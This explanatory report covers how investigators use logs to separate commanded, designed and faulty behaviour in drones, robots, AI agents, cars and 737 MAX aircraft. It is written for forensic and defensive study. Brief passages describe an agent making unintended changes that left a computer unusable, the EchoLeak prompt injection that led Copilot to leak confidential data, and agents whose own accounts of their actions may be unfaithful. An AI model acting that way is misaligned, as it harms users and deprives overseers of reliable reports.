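# Using control and sensor logs to tell intended from faulty behaviour in autonomous systems

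## What logs record and how they test a cause

Autonomous systems are machines and programs that act with little or no moment-to-moment direction from a person. They include driver-assistance systems, autopilots, drones, automated industrial plants and AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running commands and using online services. Many of these systems keep a log, a time-ordered record of the instructions they received and their readings, decisions and actions. After an accident, investigators use the log to work out why the system acted as it did.

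Aviation has used such logs the longest. Flight data recorders, crash-protected units that store an aircraft's control positions, system states and motion, were introduced in larger aircraft in 1958 (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, 2022). Modern ones record more than 1,000 parameters. Cars and industrial control systems now have recorders too. The European Union's AI Act sets logging duties for AI systems in Articles 12, 19 and 26(6). *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents with AI agents, interprets these duties as recognising that how an agent reaches an incident matters as much as the outcome.

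An investigator who opens the log of a harmful event tries to work out whether a person commanded the act, the design produced it, an AI agent chose it, or something failed. People use the word "intended" for any of the first three, so it needs a qualifier every time. A pilot who pushes the stick forward commands a descent. A drone that turns for home when its radio link drops is following its design, whatever the pilot wanted at that moment. Engineers call this "working as designed", even when the outcome is harmful. An act is the agent's choice when the model selected it and the instructions did not specify it. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, cite an agent with remote access to a user's machine that changed the system in ways nobody had intended and left the computer unusable. "Choice" here describes the agent's behaviour and does not imply a human-like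 mind.

Failure can mean that a motor burned out or a program contained a bug. It can also mean that the system received a false reading and every part downstream of it responded as designed.

### The control loop

These answers leave different traces because a machine acts through a loop. A sensor measures the machine or its surroundings. A controller, usually a computer, compares the measurement with a target and issues a command. An actuator such as a motor, brake or valve turns the command into force, the machine moves, and the sensor measures the result. A designer can log the reading, the target, the command and the response, meaning what the sensors then measured the machine doing.

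Much of the diagnosis consists of comparing commands with the vehicle's response. ArduPilot, open-source autopilot software for drones, logs both the desired and the actual roll angle. According to ArduPilot's *Diagnosing some common problems using Logs*, after a mechanical failure such as a lost propeller, the desired roll stays level while the actual roll suddenly diverges from it. In a software failure, the desired roll itself becomes erratic and the craft follows it.

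The "actual" value is only an estimate from sensors, and an error in it can make the vehicle move when it shouldn't. Strong vibration makes a drone's accelerometer-based height estimate drift, and the autopilot may then make the drone climb rapidly to correct a height error that does not exist. ArduPilot therefore also logs vibration. Levels below 30 m/s² are normally acceptable, and levels above 60 m/s² nearly always cause problems with holding position or height.

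A chain of programs controls a self-driving car, and each program can keep its own log. *AVGuard*, a forensic framework proposed by Hoque and Hasan, logs five modules, with a timestamp on each entry. Sensor entries give the rate at which the cameras, laser scanner and GPS are reporting. Perception entries list the cars, pedestrians, traffic lights and road signs that the software has recognised. Localization entries record landmarks, planning entries give the current manoeuvre (such as a left turn or a hazard stop), and control entries give acceleration, braking and steering. If a car hits a pedestrian and the perception entries contain no pedestrian, investigators would next examine the sensors and the recognition software. If the perception entries do contain the pedestrian but the planning entries never change to a hazard stop, they would examine the planner.

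Such logs keep only part of the data a vehicle produces. Hoque and Hasan estimate that a self-driving car produces about 4,000 GB a day, and their framework stores one sensor entry a second and only some of the camera frames. The log therefore misses any error that starts and ends between two entries.

Robots in homes and hospitals often lack any equivalent recorder. In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) argue that every robot should carry one. They call it an ethical black box because they think it is unethical to do without it. It would store what the robot sensed, the commands it sent to its actuators, the actual positions of its joints, and its software's high-level decisions. For a robot that takes spoken orders, they want both the raw audio and the speech recogniser's text, which would let an investigator tell whether the robot misheard an order or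 the order itself was bad.

The 2022 draft standard by Winfield and colleagues turns the proposal into data fields. These include the value demanded of each actuator, the value it reached, and a code for the robot's decision together with its reason. Data flow only from robot to recorder, so the recorder cannot disturb the robot, and new entries overwrite the oldest once the memory is full. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) had listed what to record, how often, over what time window and with what privacy protection as research questions. The draft makes the robot's clock time compulsory but leaves actuator demands, actuator positions and decisions optional. A robot could therefore comply with the draft without recording the data an investigator needs to tell a bad command from a broken joint.

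### The transcript of an AI agent

An AI agent runs through a similar loop in text. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides the log of an agent's run, or transcript, into inputs, an execution loop and outputs. The inputs are everything the agent receives before it acts: the task, the constraints on it, the available tools, and the system prompt, which is the developer's standing instructions. In the execution loop, the model writes some reasoning and issues a tool call, a recorded request to run a command or use a service. The result of the call feeds into the next step. The outputs are the final submission and, in a test, its grading. In control-loop terms, the model is the controller, tool calls are its commands, and tool results serve as its sensor readings.

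Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined how much of this survives on disk in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*. They installed OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal assistant, on a virtual computer, carried out one action at a time and compared disk images from before and after. Each tool call in the transcript includes the tool's name, its arguments and a unique identifier. The result has the same identifier, along with the output, an error flag and a timestamp. An investigator can therefore match each command to its response, much as a drone analyst matches desired roll to actual roll.

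The transcript also contains the model's chain of thought. Providers of several leading models release only a summary of it, and even the full text may not reflect what drives the model's actions. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of logging methods, counts a method as recording reasoning only if it captures explicit plans or rationales, not just prompts and actions. The survey separately assesses whether a method records the agent's permissions, which an investigator needs to tell authorised acts from unauthorised ones.

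The largest gap in the logs is the model's context, meaning all the text available to it at a given step. Software assembles the context from instructions, memory files and earlier results, and Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw does not keep the assembled whole. Kirgis and colleagues describe the same difficulty in test settings, where the benchmark, the surrounding software and the model's provider each contribute part of the context. *Beyond Predictable Paths* warns that text planted by an attacker may be gone from the context by the time anyone looks.

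Ezell and colleagues match the parts of a log to the causes they can help test. They sort causes into system factors (training, the system prompt, the code around the model), contextual factors (an unclear task, a faulty tool, a malicious web page) and cognitive errors, in which the agent overlooks or misunderstands something, makes a poor decision or carries out an action incorrectly. User prompts and outside content help test for contextual factors, and logs of the surrounding code help test for system factors. The agent's reasoning text and actions help test for all three categories, which makes them the most useful items to keep, but they are also the hardest to interpret because one passage may fit several explanations.

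### From candidate causes to findings

The same method of elimination serves for a drone and for an agent.

1. List the candidate causes, and state each precisely enough to predict what the log should contain. "Mechanical trouble" predicts almost nothing. "One motor stopped" predicts a sudden roll that the autopilot did not ask for.
2. Work out what each cause predicts in each channel, including entries that should be missing. For "working as designed" the prediction depends on the software version in use that day: Arnold and Perren (2022), in *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, point out that updates can change how an automated vehicle acts and reacts.
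3. Align the clocks. A robot and its recorder may disagree about the time, and for that reason the draft standard for the ethical black box stores both. With two clocks a second apart, a command can appear to come after the movement it caused.
4. Compare prediction with record and discard the causes that the data contradict. Engineers often do this numerically, with a residual, the difference between a measured value and the value that a model of the system predicts.
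5. Seek independent evidence on whatever survives. This may be wreckage, a witness or a second recorder. Arnold and Perren expect investigators of automated vehicles to go on examining mechanical defects and the physical surroundings, however much data the vehicle supplies.

Winfield and colleagues describe a fictional case in which Rose, an elderly woman, falls at home and her assistance robot raises no alarm. The robot's recorder shows that its link to the home's central hub kept dropping out, that its cameras and navigation sensors were producing erroneous data, and that it never registered a fall. The records don't show why the sensors failed, but a cleaner said she wiped the whole robot with disinfectant every week, which is the likely cause. The investigators then apply a counterfactual test, asking whether the alarm would have gone out if a given factor had been absent. Working sensors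 alone would not have helped, because the alarm also depended on the faulty link to the hub.

Professional investigators use a similar test. *Investigation report terminology*, from the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), defines a contributing factor as one without which the occurrence would probably not have happened, its consequences would probably not have happened or been as serious, or another contributing factor would probably not have existed. A factor must pass a test for existence (whether it was present) and a test for influence (whether it mattered). Logs are much better for testing existence than influence. A recorder can establish that a link dropped at 14:02, but showing that a working link would have changed the outcome requires a model of what the system would otherwise have done.

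Logs can rule out a cause more easily than they can prove one. If a proposed cause would have kept the altitude steady and the log shows that it fell, an investigator can rule out that cause, provided the altimeter was working correctly. If the log shows a steady altitude, it supports every cause that would produce one, including any the investigator failed to list. Because a faulty record can lead an investigator to rule out the true cause, the investigator has to test the record before using it to eliminate anything. The ATSB warns that the data in an investigation can be "vague, incomplete and misleading".

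Causes are harder to rule out when the system is an AI agent. Gruber and Hilgert kept every condition they could control the same, but OpenClaw still behaved differently from run to run. When asked for a reminder, it sometimes scheduled a job and sometimes edited a file of standing tasks. So even if there is no scheduled job, someone may still have asked for a reminder. With an agent, the same cause can usually leave any of several traces, some more likely than others.

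A recorded command also doesn't show where it came from. A car's log records the pedal's position but not what pressed it, and an order to descend in a drone's log may similarly have come from the pilot, an automatic failsafe, a bug or an intruder. According to ArduPilot, a failsafe is often the reason when users complain that a drone stopped responding to them. ArduPilot's logs give each failsafe its own error code, so an analyst can check whether one was triggered.

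In agent transcripts, messages labelled "user" may not come from the user. OpenClaw's main agent can start subordinate agents, whose transcripts show the main agent's orders as user messages. Gruber and Hilgert therefore trace each action back to its origin and grade it as directly instructed by the user, derived from an ambiguous instruction, initiated by the agent, or indeterminate. "Indeterminate" is a legitimate finding. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes to reduce the need for it by writing a delegation chain, a record of the authority under which the agent acts, at the start of every run.

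An attacker's text can also act as a command. In EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant disclose confidential data. Ezell and colleagues note that public information was not enough to determine whether Copilot mistook the hidden text for a trusted request or recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. They write that investigators would need the activity log and the model's reasoning to tell which happened.

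### An invented example: the descending drone

In a hypothetical case, a drone's log shows a descent at 3 metres per second. The log also records the vertical speed the autopilot commanded (negative means down), height from a barometer (inferred from air pressure), height from GPS, and motor output level.

| Ordered speed | Barometer | GPS | Motors | Cause that the pattern supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
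| −3 m/s | Falling at 3 m/s | Falling at 3 m/s | Reduced | The drone obeyed a command |
| 0 m/s | Falling at 3 m/s | Falling at 3 m/s | Full output | The drone lost thrust or lift |
| 0 m/s | Falling at 3 m/s | Level | Normal for hovering | The barometer gave a false reading |

If the commanded velocity was −3 m/s and both sensors measured the same velocity, the motors and propellers responded correctly. This rules out mechanical failure but doesn't show where the command came from. The investigator would then check the pilot's stick inputs and the failsafe codes.

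If a craft sinks while its ordered vertical speed is 0 and its motors are at full output, the autopilot is failing to hold the craft's height. These readings rule out a planned landing or a software order to descend, because either would have appeared in the ordered speed. The cause could still be a broken propeller, a weak battery, too much load or a strong downdraught. The roll record can narrow these down, since losing one propeller should tip the craft, while a weak battery should let it sink fairly evenly. Motor output in such a log is normally the level the autopilot requested, so it cannot prove that the propellers were turning.

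If only the barometer shows a descent, the drone probably never descended. An autopilot relying on the barometer would have tried to correct the apparent descent by climbing, and GPS would show the climb. Level flight therefore suggests that the autopilot was using another source of height data, or that the error arose in the recording and never reached the controller.

According to ArduPilot, a log that ends while the recorded height is still well above the ground usually indicates a power failure in the autopilot. Even missing data can therefore match what we would expect from a suspected cause.

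### Odds and common sources

Few real patterns are this clean, and a little probability theory helps to weigh the untidy ones. The rule, a form of Bayes' theorem, is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × (probability of the pattern under cause A ÷ probability of the pattern under cause B)

In the invented drone example, cause A is a loss of thrust and cause B is a false height reading. The drone has a history of sensor trouble, so the investigator starts with odds of 1 to 4 for lost thrust, a probability of 20%. The log then shows two height records falling together while the ordered speed is 0. The investigator estimates that this pattern appears in 90% of cases of lost thrust but only 5% of cases of false readings, because two separate sensors would have to go wrong in the same way at once. The ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18. Multiplying the starting odds by 18 gives 18 to 4,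 or 4.5 to 1, a probability of about 82% if these are the only two possible causes.

The result depends mainly on the 5%. Raising the 90% to 100% would lift the ratio only from 18 to 20, while raising the 5% to 10% would halve it to 9. A pattern strongly supports a cause when rival causes seldom produce it, but an investigator who has overlooked a rival cannot estimate how often that rival would produce the pattern.

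The 5% figure also depends on the two height records being independent. They may have a common source, meaning that both derive from the same sensor or computer and one fault can corrupt both. For example, one of the altitude channels in ArduPilot's telemetry already combines accelerometer and barometer data. An analyst who compared that channel with the raw barometer reading might treat the two as independent evidence, although a single bad barometer could affect both. If a false reading produced the double pattern in 60% of cases, the ratio would fall to 0.90 ÷ 0.60 = 1.5, and the odds of 1 to 4 would become 0.375 to 1, a probability of about 27%. A false reading would then be the more likely explanation, even though the graphs would look much the same.

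These percentages are invented, and investigators of rare accidents seldom have real frequencies to replace them. The ATSB asks whether a factor is "probable" and does not require a number. With or without numbers, investigators can easily ask whether two records share a common source whenever they agree.

An AI agent's chain of thought, tool calls and closing report all come from the same model, so a report that agrees with the reasoning adds little evidence. Tool results come from outside the model, but they usually end up in the same file, and in most agents that is a simple file that a malicious tool could overwrite, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* describes a second, separate record. While the agent writes its own account, three interceptors capture its traffic with its tools, its shell commands and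 its changes to files. A shell command that the agent left out of its account would still appear in the intercepted record. After the session, another program compares the two records and scores how faithful the agent's account was.

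## Pedal records from cars said to accelerate on their own

Unintended acceleration is when a car speeds up without its driver intending it to. Many drivers who report it say they were braking at the time. Until 2010 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had to judge such reports about Toyotas from the damaged car, the scene and the driver's testimony. Newer cars have an event data recorder, which stores a few seconds of speed, pedal and other data around a crash.

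Most modern cars link the accelerator to the engine electronically instead of by cable. Sensors in the pedal measure its position, and a computer uses the reading to open the throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine. In an electric car, the computer sets the motor's torque, or turning force, instead. Each possible cause of unexpected acceleration should leave a different pattern in the records.

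| Candidate cause | Accelerator reading | Brake record | Throttle or torque, and speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver presses the wrong pedal | Climbs quickly, at a moment when drivers normally brake | Off, or on only at the end | Both follow the accelerator |
| A mat traps the pedal, or the pedal sticks | Stays high after deliberate acceleration | On, often for a long time | Throttle stays open while the brakes hold the speed down |
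| One pedal sensor fails | The two sensors disagree | On if the driver brakes | The computer stores a fault code and limits power |
| Software or electronics open the throttle | Low | On if the driver brakes | Both rise without a matching accelerator reading |
| An electrical fault corrupts the pedal reading | High, with no foot on the pedal | On if the driver brakes | Both follow the false reading |

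When a driver presses the accelerator instead of the brake, the accelerator, throttle and speed records look the same as when the accelerator reading is corrupted. Only the brake record can distinguish the two cases, provided the driver braked.

### The Toyota recorders

By 2010 Toyota had recalled more than seven million vehicles for floor mats that trapped the accelerator and for pedals that stuck. NHTSA asked NASA to examine whether the electronics could also make cars accelerate on their own, and published the results in *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011). NHTSA also sent its own staff out to read the cars' recorders. Toyota said it had owned only one reader in North America until early 2010, and it still called the readers prototypes. To help validate the data, NHTSA compared the recorders' speed, accelerator and brake-switch readings with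 those of independent instruments on a test track.

NHTSA's (2011) companion report on the inspections describes 58 vehicles, 52 of which yielded usable data. NHTSA attributed 39 incidents to pedal misapplication and one to a trapped pedal, and judged that the other 12 did not involve unintended acceleration. In 29 of the 39 misapplication cases (74%), the recorder showed no braking. In six more, it showed braking only in the last second or so, too late to slow the car much. Claims Journal (2010) reported an earlier count in which 35 of 58 recorders showed no braking, but that count was not limited to the 39 misapplication cases.

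Three of the crashes illustrate the patterns. Each entry lists the accelerator sensor's voltage, the brake switch's state and the car's speed. The sensor outputs about 0.8 volts when the accelerator is released.

| Time before impact | Camry in traffic | Lexus on an exit ramp | Car in a parking garage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 0.90 V, off, 27 mph | 2.89 V, on, 63 mph | 3.36 V, off, 15 mph |
| 4 s | 0.78 V, off, 27 mph | 2.89 V, on, 57 mph | 3.36 V, off, 24 mph |
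| 3 s | 1.41 V, off, 26 mph | 2.89 V, on, 52 mph | 3.36 V, on, 29 mph |
| 2 s | 3.28 V, off, 26 mph | 2.93 V, on, 51 mph | 3.36 V, on, 22 mph |
| 1 s | 3.75 V, off, 27 mph | 2.93 V, on, 51 mph | 3.36 V, off, 31 mph |
| Impact | 0.78 V, off, 31 mph | 2.93 V, on, 47 mph | 3.36 V, off, 31 mph |

The Camry's driver said she pressed the brake, felt the car accelerate and pressed harder. The recorder shows the accelerator going from released to almost fully pressed at that point, and no braking.

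The Lexus driver also said he was braking, and his car's recorder showed that the brake stayed on while the accelerator hardly moved. An electrical fault that froze the pedal signal would have produced the same record, so the inspectors needed physical evidence. Dirt marks showed that the driver usually laid a rubber mat on top of the carpeted one, and with the mats stacked that way the inspectors could recreate the trapped accelerator pedal.

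The garage case is less clear. The driver reported having both feet on the brake. The accelerator reading stayed at exactly 3.36 volts, while the brake came on for about two seconds, then went off. NHTSA found nothing wrong in extra checks of the accelerator and brake circuits and classified the crash as pedal misapplication. That classification is probably right, but it depends on the circuit checks as well as the recorder data.

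The sample is biased because these recorders save data only after an impact, so they hold nothing about a surge that the driver brought under control. NHTSA found 2,203 likely complaints about Toyotas that could record pre-crash data, and only 579 of those complaints involved a crash. It also concluded that pedal misapplication did not explain the few prolonged high-speed incidents, which it attributed mainly to floor mats.

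NASA's engineers examined the electronics more directly and found no flaw in the throttle software that would cause unintended acceleration. Electromagnetic interference well above certification levels did not open the throttle in their tests. Some faults could open it by less than 5 degrees, which light braking could control. NASA could not rule out two faults combining under very specific conditions to cause unintended acceleration, but it found no evidence that this had happened on the road. The first fault in such a pair may go unnoticed until the second occurs.

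### Bookout and the missing fault code

In 24 of the 58 cars, NHTSA's inspectors also checked the onboard computers for trouble codes, which a computer records when it detects a fault. They recovered 133 codes from 15 cars and could not link any of them to acceleration. Software evidence in *Bookout v. Toyota*, tried in Oklahoma in 2013, challenged the assumption that a serious fault would leave a code.

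The case concerned a 2005 Camry that crashed in 2007, injuring the driver, Jean Bookout, and killing her passenger. Camrys began saving pre-crash data only with the 2007 model year, so the car had no record of which pedal she had pressed. Michael Barr, a software expert who had examined Toyota's source code for the plaintiffs, testified that the engine computer ran separate tasks and that a small corruption of memory could stop one while the others kept running. The task he called "Task X" calculated the throttle position and also did much of the fault detection and recording of fault codes. He argued that if this task stopped, the throttle could stay open and the computer might record nothing.

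If Barr was right, this failure would prevent the car from storing a fault code, so the absence of codes cannot rule it out. The absence is also no evidence that the failure happened, because a car that is working properly has no codes either.

Toyota replied that Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal and that nobody had shown the alleged failure occurring in her car. Barr's side had deliberately stopped the task in test vehicles, which showed what would happen if it stopped, but not how often it would stop by itself. The theory is also harder to accept because NHTSA's tests found that Toyota's brakes could overcome a fully open throttle, although repeated pumping weakens the vacuum assistance that helps the driver press the brake pedal. Barr testified that a driver who was already braking might have to release the pedal completely before a backup check would cut the throttle.

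The jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million in compensation, and the parties settled before the jury decided on punitive damages. A civil jury only has to find that a defect was more likely than not the cause, and this jury weighed the evidence about one crash. NASA looked for a demonstrated electronic cause across Toyota's cars, so its finding is compatible with the verdict.

NHTSA's brake records are still evidence against a throttle failure as the general explanation. If a throttle opened on its own, the recorder should show the driver braking, but 29 of the 39 recorders had no brake entry. Almost all of those cars were newer than Bookout's, however, so the records provide little evidence about hers.

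### Tesla's pedal logs

Tesla's cars keep their own log in addition to the crash recorder. In 2016 the owner of a Model X that had hit a building in Irvine, California, said it had accelerated by itself while his wife was parking. Citing the log, Tesla said the car was moving at 6 mph when the accelerator position jumped to 100%, and that it had "accelerated as instructed" (Autocar Pro, 2016). The data supported Tesla's claim that the motor followed the pedal reading. Tesla inferred from this that the driver had pressed the pedal.

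After a 2019 petition for a recall, NHTSA conducted a larger review, reported in *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2021). It examined 217 crashes and obtained logs, recorder data or video for 118. In 97% of the unintended-acceleration crashes with log data, the recorded accelerator position reached at least 85%. There was no recorded braking in 90%, and in the rest there was braking less than a second before impact. NHTSA found no case in which the motor produced torque without a matching accelerator reading, and concluded that drivers had pressed the wrong pedal.

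The circumstances of the crashes also support that conclusion, though less strongly than the brake data. Most happened in car parks, driveways and similar places, where drivers expect to brake. About half happened within the driver's first six months with the car, which would make sense if unfamiliarity caused mistakes. But Tesla's fleet was growing quickly, so many of its drivers were new, and NHTSA gave no figure for how many crashes would fall in those months by chance.

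The log also helped explain a crash that the petitioner had cited because the driver was outside the car and could not have pressed the accelerator. A parked Model S had moved down a sloping driveway covered in fresh snow and hit another vehicle. The log showed that the car was switched off and neither motor was producing torque. NHTSA concluded that the car had slid.

The pedal has two sensors so that the computer can detect a fault in one of them. The second sensor's voltage rises half as steeply as the first's, so it should read about 1.5 volts when the first reads 3.0. A short circuit that forced both wires to the same voltage would break this ratio, and the computer would stop responding to the accelerator. In one crash the impact damaged a pedal sensor, and the motor's torque fell to zero within 0.04 seconds. A second processor also checks both signals and calculates the torque separately.

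### One pedal reading in two records

Two sensors protect against a fault in either one. They give less protection against a fault further along, where their signals meet. NHTSA's description of the Tesla system lets one follow a pedal reading into the records:

1. The two sensors send voltages to the drive unit, which controls the motor.
2. Converters inside the drive unit turn the voltages into numbers.
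3. The drive unit uses the numbers to set the torque and sends the pedal reading over the car's internal network.
4. The log stores the reading from the network. The airbag computer receives the same reading and saves it in the event data recorder after a crash.

Suppose an error at the second step turned a released pedal into a reading of 100%. The drive unit would order full torque, and the car would surge. The log and the crash recorder would both show 100%, and the speed record would accurately confirm that the car accelerated in response to that reading. None of these records would show whether a foot was on the pedal. "100% accelerator" is the value the drive unit reported, so an investigator has to establish separately whether the pedal was down.

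By the odds calculation in the previous section, the match between log and recorder should hardly change the odds, because it would be about equally likely under either cause. The match does make a copying error in one of the two records unlikely.

A recorder can copy a car's network messages accurately and still store a false pedal position, if the message it receives is false. A laboratory test of two Honda recorders supports this, though it was not designed to. Daily, Hale and Papa (2014), in *The Reliability of Digital Forensic Data from Networked Process Control Systems*, recorded the network messages of a 2012 CR-V and a 2012 Civic on the road, then played them to an airbag computer on a bench and jolted it to simulate a crash. The unit stored the drive as though it were in a moving car. At steady speeds the recorded speed was within 2% of the true speed, but in hard braking the Civic's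 recorded speed could lag by up to 0.6 seconds.

Recorders also make errors. In 2020, Ronald Belt, an engineer who has offered several electrical explanations for Tesla crashes, proposed a theory based on the recorder report from a Model 3 that had hit its owner's house. He argued that a faulty brake-light switch had made the brake pedal act as an accelerator. NHTSA found that the report gave acceleration with the wrong sign, so it showed the car slowing down when it was speeding up. The speed, motor-speed and pedal channels all contradicted the acceleration channel. Tesla confirmed the error and later corrected its reporting software. The recorder also missed a late brake press that appeared in the log. NHTSA could resolve these discrepancies because it had the log and a video from the car's front camera.

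Belt's next theory, in *Tesla Model 3 Susceptibility to Sudden Unintended Acceleration* (2023), was that an electrical fault could raise the pedal reading at the source shared by the log and the crash recorder, without anyone touching the pedal. He drew on the work of hobbyists who had taken apart the Model 3's inverter, the unit that feeds the motor. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2023) summarises the petition and gives the proposed trigger as intermittent heavy demand on the car's 12-volt supply. Belt says the fault would also defeat the processor that checks the pedal signals.

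In Belt's account, the two pedal signals go through separate converters on the same chip, so they are only partly independent. NHTSA had rejected an earlier theory of his partly because Tesla powers the pedal sensors and the motor-speed sensor from different voltage regulators. Belt wrote in a 2023 paper that one power chip supplies the regulated voltages for the processor and both kinds of sensor. These statements can both be true, since a single power chip can contain several regulators.

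If a common fault made both converters read 20% too high, 3.0 and 1.5 volts would become 3.6 and 1.8, and a check on the two-to-one ratio would still pass. This example is an illustration, not Belt's own mechanism. The same error would barely change the reading of a released pedal. With the voltages in the Toyota Camry's record, it would have to multiply 0.78 volts almost fivefold to match the 3.75 volts of a hard press. To account for the Tesla crashes, a fault would have to change both readings by a large amount, keep their ratio the same, and then leave the car working normally.

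NHTSA opened a review of Belt's petition on 29 June 2023, covering an estimated 1.8 million vehicles. The petition was still unresolved on 20 March 2026, according to EVXL's *NHTSA Closes Tesla Unintended Acceleration Petition, Finds No Evidence of a Defect* (2026). NHTSA had just closed a different petition, which argued that the layout of Tesla's controls encourages drivers to press the wrong pedal.

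### Evidence from outside the controller

To tell a pressed pedal from a false reading, investigators need evidence that did not pass through the converters that produced the reading. A recorder could store the raw voltages from both pedal sensors through a separately powered circuit. If that circuit showed a released pedal while the drive unit reported 100%, the fault would lie in the drive unit. A small camera aimed at the driver's feet would provide more direct evidence if its clock matched the recorder's.

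Ordinary crash downloads may also leave out useful data. Paver and Friedman (2014) note in *Electronic Crash and Injury Causation Analyses* that a car can have 40 or more control modules, and investigators can download only selected data from them.

Brake data is often the best evidence available. Tesla's hydraulic brakes work independently of the motor control, and pressing the brake after a false accelerator signal has begun should trigger software that cuts the torque to zero. So if a driver was braking as the car surged, one fault must have falsified the accelerator reading, and another must have hidden the braking and defeated the cut-off. NHTSA knew of no single fault that would affect both systems. This is a stronger argument for driver error than the accelerator reading alone. The argument is weaker if the driver was touching neither pedal, because many of the Tesla crashes were over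 within three seconds and a startled driver might not have reached the brake.

Footage of the brake lights from a following driver's dashcam or a street camera can help check the car's pedal record. The investigator has to know how the lights are wired, because if a computer controls them, a fault in it may also affect the lights. If a switch at the pedal turns them on directly, they are good evidence of a foot on the brake.

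### The Gangneung re-enactment

A South Korean family presented several of these checks in court. In December 2022, a grandmother was driving a Tivoli Air, a small SUV from KG Mobility (formerly SsangYong), in Gangneung when it sped out of control for about 30 seconds and crashed. Her 12-year-old grandson, Lee Do-hyeon, died. The event data recorder showed the accelerator at 100% for the last five seconds. The family blamed the engine computer's software and sued.

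They argued that nobody would press the wrong pedal for half a minute, and pointed out that the automatic emergency brake had not worked despite repeated collision warnings. According to The Korea Herald's *Human or mechanical error?*, KG Mobility replied that the system switches itself off when the accelerator reaches 60%. That explains why the brake did nothing, but it does not independently support the pedal record, because a false reading of 100% could have switched the brake off just as a real press would.

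The brake lights were potentially better evidence, but the family said they were on in dashcam and street-camera video and the company said they were off, according to SBS News's report on the appeal, *"급발진" vs "오조작"…손자 사망 '급발진 소송' 2심 시작*. The two sides also disputed how to read the diagram of the brake-light circuit.

In April 2024 a court-appointed expert supervised a test on the accident road with a car of the same model. The family's lawyer presented the results, which The Asia Business Daily covered in *Mismatch with Manufacturer's Shift Pattern*. With the accelerator fully pressed, the test car gained much more speed than the accident car's recorder showed. In one run it went from 40 to 73 km/h in two to three seconds. Most of the speeds also differed from those predicted by KG Mobility's gear-shift data. The family took this as proof that the grandmother had not pressed the accelerator.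 The company disputed the results.

The test gives reason to doubt that the accident car responded normally to a fully pressed pedal. The result fits less well with a false pedal reading, because an engine computer acting on a false 100% would also have commanded full power, and the car should have accelerated like the test car. Braking could explain the weaker acceleration, as the family argued, but so could damage from the accident car's earlier collision with another vehicle. The test car made the 40 km/h run in drive, whereas the National Forensic Service, which had blamed the driver, believed the accident car was in neutral at that stage. The run can't refute the Service's analysis until someone establishes which gear the accident car was in.

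On 13 May 2025 the Gangneung branch of the Chuncheon District Court ruled for KG Mobility, finding that the grandmother had probably mistaken the accelerator for the brake (The Asia Business Daily, *First On-Site Driving Reenactment and Testimony from ECU Expert in Korea*). The court accepted the recorder's 100% reading as reliable, according to a professor's account in the same newspaper's *Need to Amend the Law So That Manufacturers Determine the Cause*.

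The family had to prove a defect, so the company could win without proving there was none. The grandmother never faced criminal charges, because the authorities lacked evidence of an offence. Daum's *Driver acquitted of fatal crash as court acknowledges possibility of unintended acceleration* (2023) describes another South Korean case, in which a criminal court acquitted a driver over a fatal 2020 crash after accepting that a defect was possible. The same degree of doubt can therefore defeat both a prosecution and a bereaved family's claim.

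The appeal in the Gangneung case opened on 5 March 2026. The family asked to question the forensic analyst who had examined the car and requested a further expert assessment of the re-enactment.

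## Flight recorders in the 737 MAX and fuel-cutoff crashes

A car's recorder usually stores one accelerator reading, so investigators have to find out separately whether the driver pressed the pedal. An airliner's flight data recorder has separate channels for the pilots' commands, the automatic systems' commands and the aircraft's response. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, investigators used these channels to trace each dive to one false sensor reading. Investigators of an Air India crash and a China Eastern crash have a harder problem, because the recorders show both engines' fuel switches going to cutoff but have no channel for what moved the switches.

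### How MCAS worked

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, minutes after leaving Jakarta, and all 189 people on board died. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019 shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing 157. Both aircraft were 737 MAX 8s, and in both an automatic function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) repeatedly pushed the nose down.

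MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, a small wing at the tail that an electric motor can tilt. Pilots tilt it, or "trim" it, with thumb switches on the control wheel so they don't have to keep pushing or pulling to hold the nose steady. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, and they tended to lift the nose further when it was already high. Boeing added MCAS to counter this by trimming the nose down at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift.

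A vane on each side of the nose turns with the airflow and measures its angle. In the original design, MCAS used only one of the two vanes. It operated only with the flaps up and the autopilot off, and it trimmed for up to about ten seconds at a time. A pilot could interrupt it with the thumb switches, but it could start again five seconds after the pilot let go. Two cutout switches disconnected the trim motor. Each of these rules implies a specific pattern in the recorder data, which made MCAS easier to identify than a vaguer explanation such as "a trim problem".

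### The recorder data from both flights

Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, published the first Lion Air data in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2018). The left angle-of-attack reading was about 20 degrees higher than the right until the recording ended. The left stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, ran for most of the flight. Soon after the pilots raised the flaps, the recorder registered ten seconds of automatic nose-down trim, followed by nose-up trim from the pilots. The automatic trim stopped when they extended the flaps again and resumed after they retracted them. It recurred more than 20 times before the final dive, and the pilots countered it each time with nose-up trim.

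The Ethiopian recording is shorter and easier to follow. The times and values below come from the Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Preliminary Report* (2019). A lower stabilizer value means more nose-down trim.

| Time (UTC) | Recorded event | Stabilizer position |
|---|---|---|
| 05:38:44 | Left and right angle-of-attack readings separate; the left soon reaches 74.5°, the right peaks at 15.3° | – |
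| 05:39:55 | Autopilot disengages | 4.6 units |
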